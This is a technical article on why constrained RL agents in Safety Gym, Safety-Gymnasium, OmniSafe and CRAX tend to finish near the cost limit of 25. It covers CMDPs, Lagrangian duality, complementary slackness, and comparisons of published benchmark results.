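# Boundary-hugging by safe reinforcement learning agents in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

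## The benchmarks, the cost signal and the limit of 25

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Much of the research uses simulated robots, and since 2019 many groups have compared their algorithms on OpenAI's Safety Gym and its successors. Agents trained on these benchmarks often finish with average harm close to the limit. They may also travel along the edge of a danger zone, because the benchmarks count no harm until the robot is inside it. "Boundary-hugging" can refer to either effect, but the two have different causes and neither implies the other.

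### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action or, more often, to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish). Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events separately from the reward.

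A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe event. OpenAI's post announcing the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can remain the best strategy. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind the post, adds that nobody can check before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behavior, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything.

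The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) = E[ Σ r_t ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ c_t ] ≤ d

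where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, the sums run over one episode, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The sum of the c_t is the episode cost, and d is the cost limit. Since the constraint applies to an average, single episodes may exceed d without breaking it.

Below the limit, cost no longer affects the objective. A policy with an average episode cost of 3 scores no better than one with 24 if both earn the same reward. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system usefully safer, and they treat the limit, d, as that point. The argument is reasonable where someone has worked out the tolerable level, but much weaker where d is a round number in a simulator. Whether a trained agent's closeness to the limit is a defect depends a good deal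 on which case applies.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and puts a robot in a cluttered arena. The Point robot moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forward or back. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so it must coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

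In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked spot, and then a new spot appears elsewhere while the rest of the layout stays the same. In Button it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it pushes a box into a target area. Each task repeats until the episode ends after 1,000 steps, so the episode's reward depends largely on how many goals the robot completes. *Goal*, a documentation page for Safety-Gymnasium, the later version of the benchmark, gives the reward formula. The robot earns a small reward in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the goal, plus a bonus on arrival. The distance rewards add up to the same total whichever route the robot takes, but going around an obstacle takes time in which it could have reached more goals.

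The clutter comes in several forms:

- Hazards are circles on the ground with no physical substance. The robot can drive straight through one, and pays for being inside.
- Vases are light, fragile blocks, and the robot pays for touching or moving them.
- Pillars are rigid and fixed in place, and contact incurs cost.
- Gremlins are objects that move about quickly, so the robot has to stay out of their path.
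- In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs cost.

Each pairing of robot and task has a level 0 with no unsafe elements, a level 1 with some and a level 2 with many. The nine pairings therefore give 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. Environment names combine the robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. Goal at level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, but the vase doesn't count toward the cost signal. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which count. The simulator randomizes the layout at the start of every episode, which prevents an agent from memorizing one safe route. The robot navigates with simulated lidar, a ring of sensors that detect the distance and direction of surrounding objects.

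By default, the cost at each step is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all sources of cost into one such signal, so a step spent inside a hazard while touching a vase still has a cost of 1.

### Twenty-five steps in a thousand

With a 0/1 cost and episodes of 1,000 steps, the episode cost is the number of unsafe steps, not the number of accidents. A limit of d = 25 therefore allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5 percent of steps. A robot that drives into a hazard and stays there for 25 steps has the same episode cost as one that enters 25 different hazards for one step each.

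The environment supplies the cost signal but sets no limit. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the limit to the human designer. The figure of 25 comes from their baseline runs, where it was a hyperparameter like network size or batch size. Later benchmarks and libraries kept it, which makes results easier to compare, but in the simulator the 26th unsafe step is no different from the first 25.

### Safety-Gymnasium and the algorithm libraries

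Safety Gym depended on a Python interface to MuJoCo whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on current software and added a Racecar robot with realistic steering, a four-legged Ant, and a pair of robotic hands with limits on their finger joints. It also added tasks in which the agent sees only camera images and tasks in which several agents control different limbs of one body.

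Two of the additions, the Velocity and Circle tasks, matter especially for boundary-hugging. In the Velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns more reward the faster it runs, but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* sets this limit at half the top speed reached by an agent trained without any constraint. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for running quickly around a ring. Boundary walls cut off part of the ring, and the robot incurs a cost for going beyond them. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* traces the idea to the 2017 paper that introduced Constrained Policy Optimization, an early algorithm for such problems. Safety Gym also had a Circle task, but only for debugging.

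Ji and colleagues also criticized the 0/1 cost they had inherited, because it is the same whether the agent nudges a vase or hits it hard. Safety-Gymnasium can report graded costs, but by default it still reduces each step's cost to 0 or 1.

A benchmark provides the environment, the reward and the cost, but not the learning algorithm or the value of d. OpenAI published its baseline algorithms as Safety Starter Agents, and the Safety-Gymnasium team released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, alongside its environments. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate, broader library from much the same group. It includes methods that learn from fresh experience, stored data or a learned model of the environment, and the team tested it on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They built it partly because OpenAI had not updated its code since release.

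Results can depend as much on the library as on the algorithm. The Safety-Gymnasium paper compares two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian, a common constrained algorithm, on PointGoal1 with a limit of d = 25. SafePO's version finished at 1.50 times the limit, or roughly 38 unsafe steps, and OpenAI's finished at 0.77 times the limit, or roughly 19.

In the same paper, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, averaged about 48 unsafe steps per episode on PointGoal1, 399 on CarButton1 and 944 on the Ant velocity task. Staying within the limit of 25 therefore means roughly halving PPO's unsafe steps on PointGoal1 and cutting them to about a thirty-eighth on the Ant task.

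The limit of 25 means 25 unsafe steps per episode only when it is applied to the undiscounted episode cost. Ji and colleagues, however, define the CMDP with discounted sums, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and they train with γ = 0.99. Under that discount, a 0/1 cost could never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a figure of 944 has to be an undiscounted count. A steady rate of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 gives a discounted total of only about 2.5.

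The newest benchmark in the family is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026. It runs simulation and training together on graphics processors and is up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. Its navigation and velocity tasks descend from Safety-Gymnasium, and it keeps the default cost limit of d = 25. Most of the inherited tasks are deliberately harder, however, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

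### The families of algorithms

All of these libraries include unconstrained PPO as a baseline. The constrained methods differ in how they use the cost limit d in training. Primal-dual methods such as PPO-Lagrangian (PPOLag) alternate between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ, which weights the cost they subtract from the reward. Trust-region methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limit how far each update may move the policy and choose the update so that the predicted cost stays within d. Penalty methods such as P3O subtract a fixed or scheduled penalty for cost, or for cost above d, from the objective. CRPO has no multiplier and updates the policy to improve reward when the estimated cost is within d and to reduce cost when it is not. State-augmentation methods such as Sauté add the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. Early-termination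 methods end the episode once the agent has broken the constraint.

### The cost limit and the hazard edge

In PointGoal1, the Point robot moves around a square arena about three units across, with eight hazard circles scattered over the floor. A hazard in Safety-Gymnasium starts adding cost when the robot's distance from the hazard's center falls to the hazard's radius, which puts the hazard edge at the rim of the circle. If the next goal appears on the far side of a hazard and driving straight through takes ten steps inside the circle, that route adds 10 to the episode cost.

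One policy takes five such shortcuts in every two episodes and otherwise stays well clear of every circle. Its average episode cost is 25, exactly at the limit, although it never follows a hazard's edge. Another policy never enters a circle but passes just outside each one to save time. Its episode cost is 0, so it looks perfectly safe in a table of results, even though a slight skid would put the robot inside a hazard.

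The robot's lidar detects nearby hazards, so a policy can respond to them at each step. But the usual observations include neither a running count of unsafe steps nor the value of d, which is why Sauté has to add a budget to them. A standard agent can't tell mid-episode that it has used 20 of its 25 allowed unsafe steps. If its average cost ends up near 25, that is because the training algorithm compares costs with d over many episodes and adjusts the policy.

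A designer can also move either boundary without moving the other. Lowering the cost limit d from 25 to 10 allows fewer shortcuts through the hazard circles, but the circles stay the same size and the robot can still skirt them at no cost. Drawing each circle slightly larger than the real danger moves the robot's cost-free path farther from the danger, but the limit stays at 25 steps inside. The margin for the cost limit is measured in unsafe steps per episode, while the margin for the hazard edge is measured in distance, or in speed in the Velocity tasks.

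## Why the best permitted policy usually spends the whole cost budget

The constrained problem gives no extra reward for staying further below the cost limit. If driving through hazards saves time, a policy that averages 10 unsafe steps under a limit of 25 could take a few more shortcuts, reach more goals and still comply. The best permitted policy therefore tends to reach the cost limit, regardless of the algorithm.

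### A robot with one shortcut

Suppose a robot makes one decision per episode. It can take a detour, which earns a reward of 10 at no cost, or a shortcut through a hazard, which earns 20 but puts it inside the hazard for 100 steps. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is 10 + 10p and its average episode cost is 100p. The cost limit is d = 25.

The limit rules out any p above 0.25, and reward rises with p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.25. The robot then earns 12.5 on average, and its average cost is exactly 25. A more cautious robot with p = 0.1 has an average cost of 10, but it earns 1.5 less, and the lower cost doesn't count toward the objective.

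The same reasoning applies to much more complicated tasks. Suppose a cautious policy has an average cost of 10, and a reckless one earns more reward at an average cost of 110. An agent could choose between them at random before each episode, following the reckless policy 15 percent of the time. Its average cost would be 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 110 = 25, which is still within the limit, and its average reward would be higher than the cautious policy's. So the cautious policy isn't the best one permitted. The same is true of any policy that leaves part of the budget unused, as long as some other policy earns more.

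A single policy can replace the coin flip between two policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. For any weighted average of two policies' visit patterns, there is a single policy that produces it. Reward and cost are both sums over visits, so they average in the same proportions.

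### The Lagrangian and complementary slackness

The standard way to analyze a constrained problem is to put a price on the constraint. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0

where J_R and J_C are the average episode reward and cost, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays r_t − λc_t.

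For the robot with the shortcut, the Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = 10 + 10p − λ(100p − 25) = 10 + 25λ + (10 − 100λ)p

The shortcut is worth taking every time if 10 − 100λ is positive, which means λ is below 0.1, and never if λ is above 0.1.

| Price λ | Best p at that price | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 16.25 |
| 0.1 | any | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 15 |

The last column never falls below 12.5, the best permitted reward. A policy that stays within the limit has J_C − d at or below zero, so its score in L is at least its own reward. The maximum of L is therefore an upper bound on the best permitted reward. The optimal multiplier, λ*, is the value of λ that makes this bound as low as possible. Here λ* = 0.1, which gives a bound of 12.5. When the lowest bound equals the best permitted reward, as it does here, the problem has zero duality gap.

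Zero duality gap leads directly to a condition known as complementary slackness:

λ* (J_C(π*) − d) = 0

where π* is the best permitted policy. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, prove the general version in a few lines. In the notation used here, the best permitted reward J_R(π*) equals the maximum of L at λ*. That maximum is at least L(π*, λ*), which is J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d). Since π* respects the limit, this last expression is at least J_R(π*). The chain starts and ends with the same number, so the term λ*(J_C(π*) − d) has to be zero.

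At the optimum, the limit's Lagrange multiplier times the unspent budget is zero, so at least one of them must be zero. If the multiplier is positive, meaning that relaxing the limit slightly would bring in more reward, the average cost must equal the limit exactly. In the robot example, the multiplier is 0.1 and the average cost equals the limit of 25, so the product is 0.1 × (25 − 25) = 0.

Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its average cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Zero duality gap is a standard property of convex problems, but the proof was needed because reward and cost are not convex functions of a policy. Always taking the detour satisfies Slater's condition here, since its cost is 25 units below the limit. The proof covers discounted sums and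 unrestricted policies, and they also show that the result holds almost exactly for sufficiently flexible neural networks.

When the limit is zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a 0/1 cost below zero, so the theorem no longer applies. For the one-shortcut robot, any Lagrange multiplier of 0.1 or more is still optimal, but only because its problem is so simple.

### What one more unsafe step is worth

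For the robot, the best average reward available under a limit d is R*(d) = 10 + d/10 up to d = 100, and R*(d) = 20 beyond that. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 lets p rise from 0.25 to 0.26, which adds 0.1 to the reward, and this increase equals λ*. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, in general, the optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the limit moves, wherever that rate exists. Economists call this multiplier a shadow price. In Safety Gym its unit would be reward per additional unsafe step allowed in an average episode.

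Paternain and colleagues also proved that R*(d) is concave, so each further unit of allowed cost adds at most as much reward as the one before. The robot's line is straight because it has only one kind of shortcut. In a cluttered arena, the best policy would use a small budget for the shortcuts that save the most time per unsafe step, and a larger budget would add shortcuts that save progressively less. λ* therefore falls or stays level as the limit loosens, and it stays at zero once it gets there. Cutting the limit by k units loses at least λ*k units of reward, and a deep cut can lose much more.

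The multiplier λ* also has an upper bound. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, a 2026 paper on choosing among controllers, derives one by comparing the optimum with any policy that stays strictly inside the cost limit. In terms of reward, λ* can't exceed the reward the safer policy gives up divided by the amount of the cost budget it leaves unused. The detour gives up 2.5 in reward and leaves 25 of the budget unused, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the robot's λ*.

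### The right price does not fix the policy

At λ* = 0.1, the Lagrangian equals 12.5 for every value of p, so λ* alone does not make a robot stop at an average cost of 25. Never taking the shortcut and always taking it score the same, although their average costs are 0 and 100. A designer who knew λ* in advance and trained an ordinary agent on reward minus 0.1 times cost could end up with either policy.

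The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) has a similar example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns a point of reward but lowers a second total, which the agent must keep at zero or above. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best policy moves right from there with probability one third. That brings the second total to zero and earns 0.5, twice as much as always staying put. An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, so no single combined reward can make this mixture the only best policy.

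Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every best permitted policy also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other maximizers may break the constraint or earn less reward. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. At the optimal multipliers, the Lagrangian gives the agent the same reward everywhere, so every policy maximizes it. They expect such ties to be common, because constrained problems often require randomization. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives the same warning for robots with continuous controls.

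Ties matter less when shortcuts vary smoothly in quality. With a penalty of λ* per unsafe step, the agent would take only the shortcuts that earn more than λ* per unsafe step, and its average cost would be close to the limit without deliberate randomizing. In either case, a primal-dual algorithm does not know λ* in advance, so it keeps adjusting the penalty to bring the measured cost to the limit d. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) accordingly describes the limit as a setpoint, the engineering term for a target such as the temperature on a thermostat.

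### When the limit does not bind

Sometimes the best unconstrained policy is already within the limit. If the robot's limit were 150, it would take the shortcut every time, at a cost of 100, and using the remaining 50 units would not increase its reward. The PPO agent that averaged about 48 unsafe steps on PointGoal1 would have complied with a limit of 60 without any safety training.

A higher cost may also bring no extra reward. If the detour and the shortcut both earned 10, every p from 0 to 0.25 would be equally good, and the average cost could be anywhere from 0 to 25. Complementary slackness would hold with λ* = 0 at any of these costs, so the agent's final cost would depend on its starting point and the details of training.

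Restricting the policy can also leave budget unspent. A robot that must make the same choice in every episode can only pick p = 0 or p = 1, and only p = 0 stays within the budget. The robot then earns a reward of 10 and spends nothing, even though more cost would bring more reward. The duality gap is now 2.5, so complementary slackness no longer applies. This matters less in Safety Gym because the layout changes every episode. A robot with a fixed rule can cut through the hazard in a quarter of the layouts and go around it in the others.

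These results describe the optimum, and a trained agent may be far from it. An agent that hasn't learned to exploit shortcuts can finish well below the limit, and a clumsy one can use up the whole budget without earning any reward. In Ray and colleagues' runs with the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian averaged essentially none of the reward that plain PPO earned. A final cost near 25 is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found the best permitted policy.

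### Is the limit a saturation point?

Whether spending the full budget is acceptable depends on whether the limit d marks a saturation point, below which reducing cost further has no benefit, as Ray and colleagues assume. They raise the idea while explaining why they prefer constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which tries to improve several quantities at once and has no standard equivalent of a threshold. If it does, a robot that sacrifices reward to reduce its cost from 25 to 10 is wasting that reward.

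Some harms matter only once they pass a threshold. Stooke and colleagues mention wear and tear on a robot's parts as something a designer might limit. If a part can take 25 rough contacts per shift and a technician replaces it after every shift anyway, 24 contacts are no worse than 3. Injuries to people are different because each one adds harm, however few came before.

Ray and colleagues' own scoring rules are hard to reconcile with saturation. To judge safety during training, they divide an agent's total cost by its total steps. They count cost below the limit as well as above it, on the grounds that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. Of two agents that satisfy the constraint and earn the same reward, they rank the one with the lower cost rate higher. Saturation concerns the finished policy and the cost rate concerns training, but a step inside a hazard is the same event in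 both, so it is hard to see why cost below the limit of 25 should matter only during training.

The choice of 25 as the cost limit is a more serious problem for the argument. Ray and colleagues use it for all 18 constrained environments and give no reason. Stooke and colleagues set the limit at 200 in a demonstration on DoggoButton1, one of those 18 environments. The two limits cannot both be the saturation point for the same robot among the same hazards, and neither paper gives evidence that its limit is.

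Ray and colleagues also cite NASA's safety requirements to support the use of constraints, but NASA requires more than meeting a threshold. NASA's *System Safety* page describes adequate safety as meeting a minimum tolerable level and also being as safe as reasonably practicable, however safe the system already is. The cost limit can express the first requirement. The second would require considering, even at a cost of 25, how much reward the agent would lose by reducing the cost to 10. The one-shortcut robot would lose 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 units, or 12 percent of its reward. Whether that is a reasonable sacrifice is for the designer to decide, but the constrained problem does not include that decision.

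Even a perfectly chosen saturation point would be a risky target, because nobody observes a policy's true average cost. At p = 0.25, the robot's episode cost is 100 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 episodes (30,000 steps) for the Point and Car robots. Over 30 independent episodes, the robot's measured average would have a standard error of about 8 and would exceed 25 almost half the time. A robot with a true average of 30, which breaks the limit, would still have a measured average of 25 or less in 28 percent of such batches. To pass a 30-episode check 95 percent of the time, the robot would need a true average of about 14, and its reward would fall from 12.5 to 11.4.

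A designer can allow for this by setting d below the tolerable level. Stooke and colleagues note that small violations matter less if the constraint already includes a safety margin. Ray and colleagues do not say that their limit of 25 includes one.

### An allowance, or a badly chosen number

If a designer has decided that 25 unsafe steps are tolerable, has allowed for measurement error and would gain nothing from a lower figure, an agent that averages 25 is behaving as intended. An agent that stopped at 5 would give up reward to avoid unsafe steps the designer had already accepted. In the shortcut example, its reward would be 10.5 instead of 12.5.

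If a designer sees the agent settle at a cost of 25 and would have preferred 10, the problem was misspecified because it gave no value to lower cost. A better optimizer would only reach 25 more reliably. The designer can lower the limit d or add a penalty for cost below it. Misspecification is the better diagnosis for the published benchmarks, since 25 is a convention and nobody has shown that the unsafe steps it allows are harmless. That is a fault in the choice of limit, and an algorithm that settles at 25 has still solved the problem as specified.

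## Where final costs land in the published results

The published results only partly support the theory that an agent that could earn more by taking more risks should finish with an average cost equal to the limit. On CRAX's hazard-avoidance tasks, most constrained agents finish within two units of 25. In the older OmniSafe and SafePO results, agents more often finish above the limit on navigation tasks and well below it on velocity tasks. The way the teams measured final cost probably explains only part of the difference.

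### OmniSafe: over on navigation, under on velocity

OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* has one of the broadest sets of final costs. The team trained every algorithm for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. There were eight navigation tasks (Goal and Button at levels 1 and 2, each with the Point and Car robots) and six velocity tasks. Plain PPO averaged between 56 and 374 unsafe steps per episode on the navigation tasks and between 165 and 960 on the velocity tasks, so on every task agents needed some safety training to stay within the limit.

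This section covers ten of the constrained algorithms. Three are PPOLag, CPO and P3O. TRPOLag and RCPO adjust a Lagrange multiplier, like PPOLag (TRPO, or Trust Region Policy Optimization, is an older algorithm related to PPO). CPPOPID and TRPOPID adjust the multiplier with the feedback controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed, and PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS add a projection step to each update. The averages below are unweighted means of OmniSafe's published costs, with the lowest and highest task costs in brackets.

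| Algorithm | Navigation cost | Tasks above 25 (of 8) | Velocity cost | Tasks above 25 (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 32.6 (13.8–55.5) | 5 | 12.8 (3.4–28.0) | 1 |
| TRPOLag | 28.7 (20.4–40.0) | 6 | 22.8 (9.0–59.6) | 1 |
| RCPO | 33.4 (22.9–45.0) | 6 | 12.9 (3.0–22.6) | 0 |
| CPPOPID | 30.2 (14.6–48.4) | 6 | 11.4 (3.8–19.1) | 0 |
| TRPOPID | 24.0 (15.2–30.0) | 4 | 13.8 (7.4–20.5) | 0 |
| CPO | 40.1 (28.8–48.9) | 8 | 12.1 (0.2–21.9) | 0 |
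| PCPO | 42.8 (23.0–51.9) | 7 | 13.6 (0.2–19.1) | 0 |
| CUP | 78.6 (19.0–173.7) | 7 | 13.9 (4.3–24.7) | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 33.7 (17.9–46.8) | 7 | 13.3 (2.4–29.8) | 1 |
| P3O | 50.3 (28.5–85.9) | 8 | 38.3 (16.3–126.4) | 2 |

On the navigation tasks, 64 of the 80 results exceed the limit of 25, and only 24 are within five units of it. TRPOPID's average of 24.0 is close to the limit, but it combines four tasks that finished above the limit with four that finished below. On the velocity tasks, only 5 of 60 results exceed the limit, and more than half are below 15. PPOLag finished at 3.4 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and could have taken about 22 more unsafe steps per episode without exceeding the limit.

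CPO's final cost was above the limit on every navigation task and below it on every velocity task, although the limit and the amount of training were the same. The task evidently affects final cost as much as the algorithm does.

An agent can incur a high cost without gaining reward from it. On CarButton1, the ten constrained algorithms had costs from 14.6 to 103.2, but none earned a reward above 1.5, while PPO earned 17.5. On CarGoal1, P3O had a cost of 50.6 and a slightly negative reward. The argument for using the whole cost budget holds only if an agent can turn unsafe steps into reward, and these agents mostly had not learned to.

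### What the unused steps would have bought

The unused budget on the velocity tasks is less puzzling given how little reward it would have added. On HalfCheetah, PPO earned 6,922 at a cost of 919, and PPOLag earned 2,946 at a cost of 3.4. PPO's extra reward comes to about 4.3 units per additional unsafe step. At that rate, the 22 steps PPOLag left unused would have added about 94 to its reward, or 3 percent.

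On PointGoal1, the same comparison gives about 0.42 units of reward per unsafe step. At that rate, 22 unsafe steps would add about 9 units, or 70 percent of the 13.0 that PPOLag earned there. These figures are rough because neither agent was necessarily the best possible at its level of cost, and the first few unsafe steps may add more reward than the average one. The difference from the velocity tasks is still large. A velocity agent loses little reward by stopping short of the cost limit, because running slightly too fast for a few extra steps barely changes the distance it covers.

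In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested this more directly by training an agent, UCP, that takes the budget as an input, so they could change it without retraining. On most velocity tasks a larger budget made little difference to reward, and on Ant and Walker2d (a two-legged walker) UCP outperformed the other methods at almost no cost. On the navigation tasks the budget clearly mattered. On CarGoal2, they gave a version of the agent separate budgets for hazards, contact with vases and moving vases. Raising each budget from zero to 15 increased its reward from −0.33 to 14.15 and its total cost from 4.3 to 12.5.

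In theory, the best policy within the cost limit uses the whole budget, even when doing so barely increases reward. But a training algorithm has to find that policy from noisy samples, and it can easily miss a 3 percent gain.

### SafePO's results are similar, but not independent

In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues report final costs for SafePO, also with a limit of 25. The main comparison covers eight constrained algorithms on 20 level-1 navigation tasks and the six velocity tasks. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the training length as 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo.

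About a fifth of the 160 navigation results are within five units of the limit, and a little over half exceed it. The rest include many agents that hardly did anything. On DoggoGoal1, even with the longer training, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of zero and earned 5 percent of PPO's reward. On AntPush1, seven of the eight algorithms had a cost of zero and the eighth had a cost of 0.7, although PPO's cost was 48.

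The velocity results again fall mostly below 25. Ji and colleagues say that all the constrained algorithms keep their average cost within the limit on these tasks. This is true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks, but 4 of the 48 individual results exceed 25, including TRPO-Lagrangian's 59.9 on Humanoid.

OmniSafe's TRPOLag had a cost of 59.6 on that same task, and the two rewards were 6,552 and 6,551. CPO's results on CarGoal2 also nearly match, with a reward of 3.55 and a cost of 32.63 in SafePO against 3.56 and 32.66 in OmniSafe. Separately trained agents would be unlikely to agree so closely. Much the same group built both libraries, so they may have reused some runs, though that is an inference. It would be unwise to count the two tables as independent confirmation of each other.

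Other entries differ a great deal, such as PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarButton1, which was 11.9 in SafePO and 55.5 in OmniSafe. A reader would conclude from the first figure alone that the algorithm is very cautious on this task, and from the second alone that it ignores the limit.

### A much tighter cluster in CRAX

The CRAX results look far closer to the theory. In the main runs, Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as OmniSafe, and did this ten times from different random numbers (seeds). The cost limit was again 25, but this doesn't always mean 25 unsafe steps, because in some tasks the cost per step rises as the robot goes deeper into a hazard. Episodes also vary in length, from 200 to 2,000 steps.

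Four of the tasks involve avoiding hazards or boundaries while navigating or reaching: Point Goal, Point Push, Point Circle and Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm has to touch a target. With five constrained algorithms (PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO) and three difficulty levels, these tasks give 60 final costs. Of these, 47 are within two units of the limit and 54 are within five. In OmniSafe's navigation results, 24 of 80 final costs are within five units.

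The agents in CRAX also stay near the cost limit when their training settings change. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS in runs of 300 million steps, varying one shared setting at a time. The settings included the learning rate, the bonus for random actions, and the "clip" that restricts how far one update can change the policy. On Point Goal, all 42 combinations of algorithm and settings had costs between 23.3 and 25.5, while their rewards ranged from 26.2 to 37.4.

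The pattern is more striking in Point Push, where costs ranged only from 21.1 to 26.4 while rewards ranged from 4.0 to 82.1. Without the bonus for random actions, PPOLag earned 4.7 at a cost of 24.6. With a tighter clip and the usual bonus, it earned 81.2 at a cost of 24.9. The first agent could barely push a block to a target, but it used nearly as much of its budget as the second. A cost near 25 shows that the algorithm is controlling cost, but gives almost no information about how well the agent does the task.

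For PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, the settings specific to each method made little difference on Point Goal either. Raising the learning rate of PPOLag's multiplier tenfold changed the cost from 24.5 to 25.0 and the reward from 34.5 to 34.1. PPOSauté's cost, by contrast, ranged from 0.2 to 99.8 on the same task, depending on how it discounted the budget. The shared settings mattered more on Reacher Reach, where P3O's cost rose as high as 49.8 with a low policy learning rate, and PPOLag's reached 32.0 without the bonus for random actions.

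These sweeps used only three seeds per setting, which can make results look more consistent than they are. With its standard settings, PPOLag had a cost of 25.2 on Point Push in a three-seed sweep of 500 million steps, but averaged 17.6 in the main runs, which were equally long and used ten seeds. The Point Goal figures are more reliable because results on that task vary little between seeds.

### Moving the limit

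Costs could cluster around 25 for reasons other than the limit. A sensible route through the hazards might happen to incur a cost of about 25 under any limit. Changing the limit and checking whether the costs change with it would test this.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. They found that it reliably adapted to each limit in all environments and earned less reward as the limit became tighter. This is the best evidence that agents track the limit itself, because the robots and hazards stayed the same and only the limit changed.

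The test results also fit another prediction of the theory. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the agents' reward by substantially more than raising the limit from 25 to 35 increased it. Paternain and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, so we would expect this pattern.

The test covered only one algorithm, and an agent can adapt to a limit without reaching it. For example, on the easiest version of Humanoid Height, in which a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, PPOLag's cost was 6.4 when the limit was the standard 25.

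Results from two other algorithms offer some support. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduced a primal-dual method that adds an extra correction whenever cost exceeds the limit. The method adapted to each of the several limits it was trained with on PointGoal. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that UCP's reward on CarGoal1 rose with the budget, as it should when a constraint is active.

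### Agents that stay below the limit

The clearest exception to boundary-hugging in CRAX is SACLag, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Tomilin and colleagues compared it with PPOLag on four tasks. On Point Goal and Ant Velocity, SACLag settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4, while PPOLag used most of the cost budget and earned more reward.

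Reusing old experience doesn't seem to fully explain this. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also built their agents on SAC, and their three variants that constrained only the average cost finished with costs of 19.2, 21.1 and 24.4 on CarGoal1, all under the budget of 25. The cause may be something specific to the CRAX version, such as how it estimates future cost or adjusts its multiplier, but nobody has tested this.

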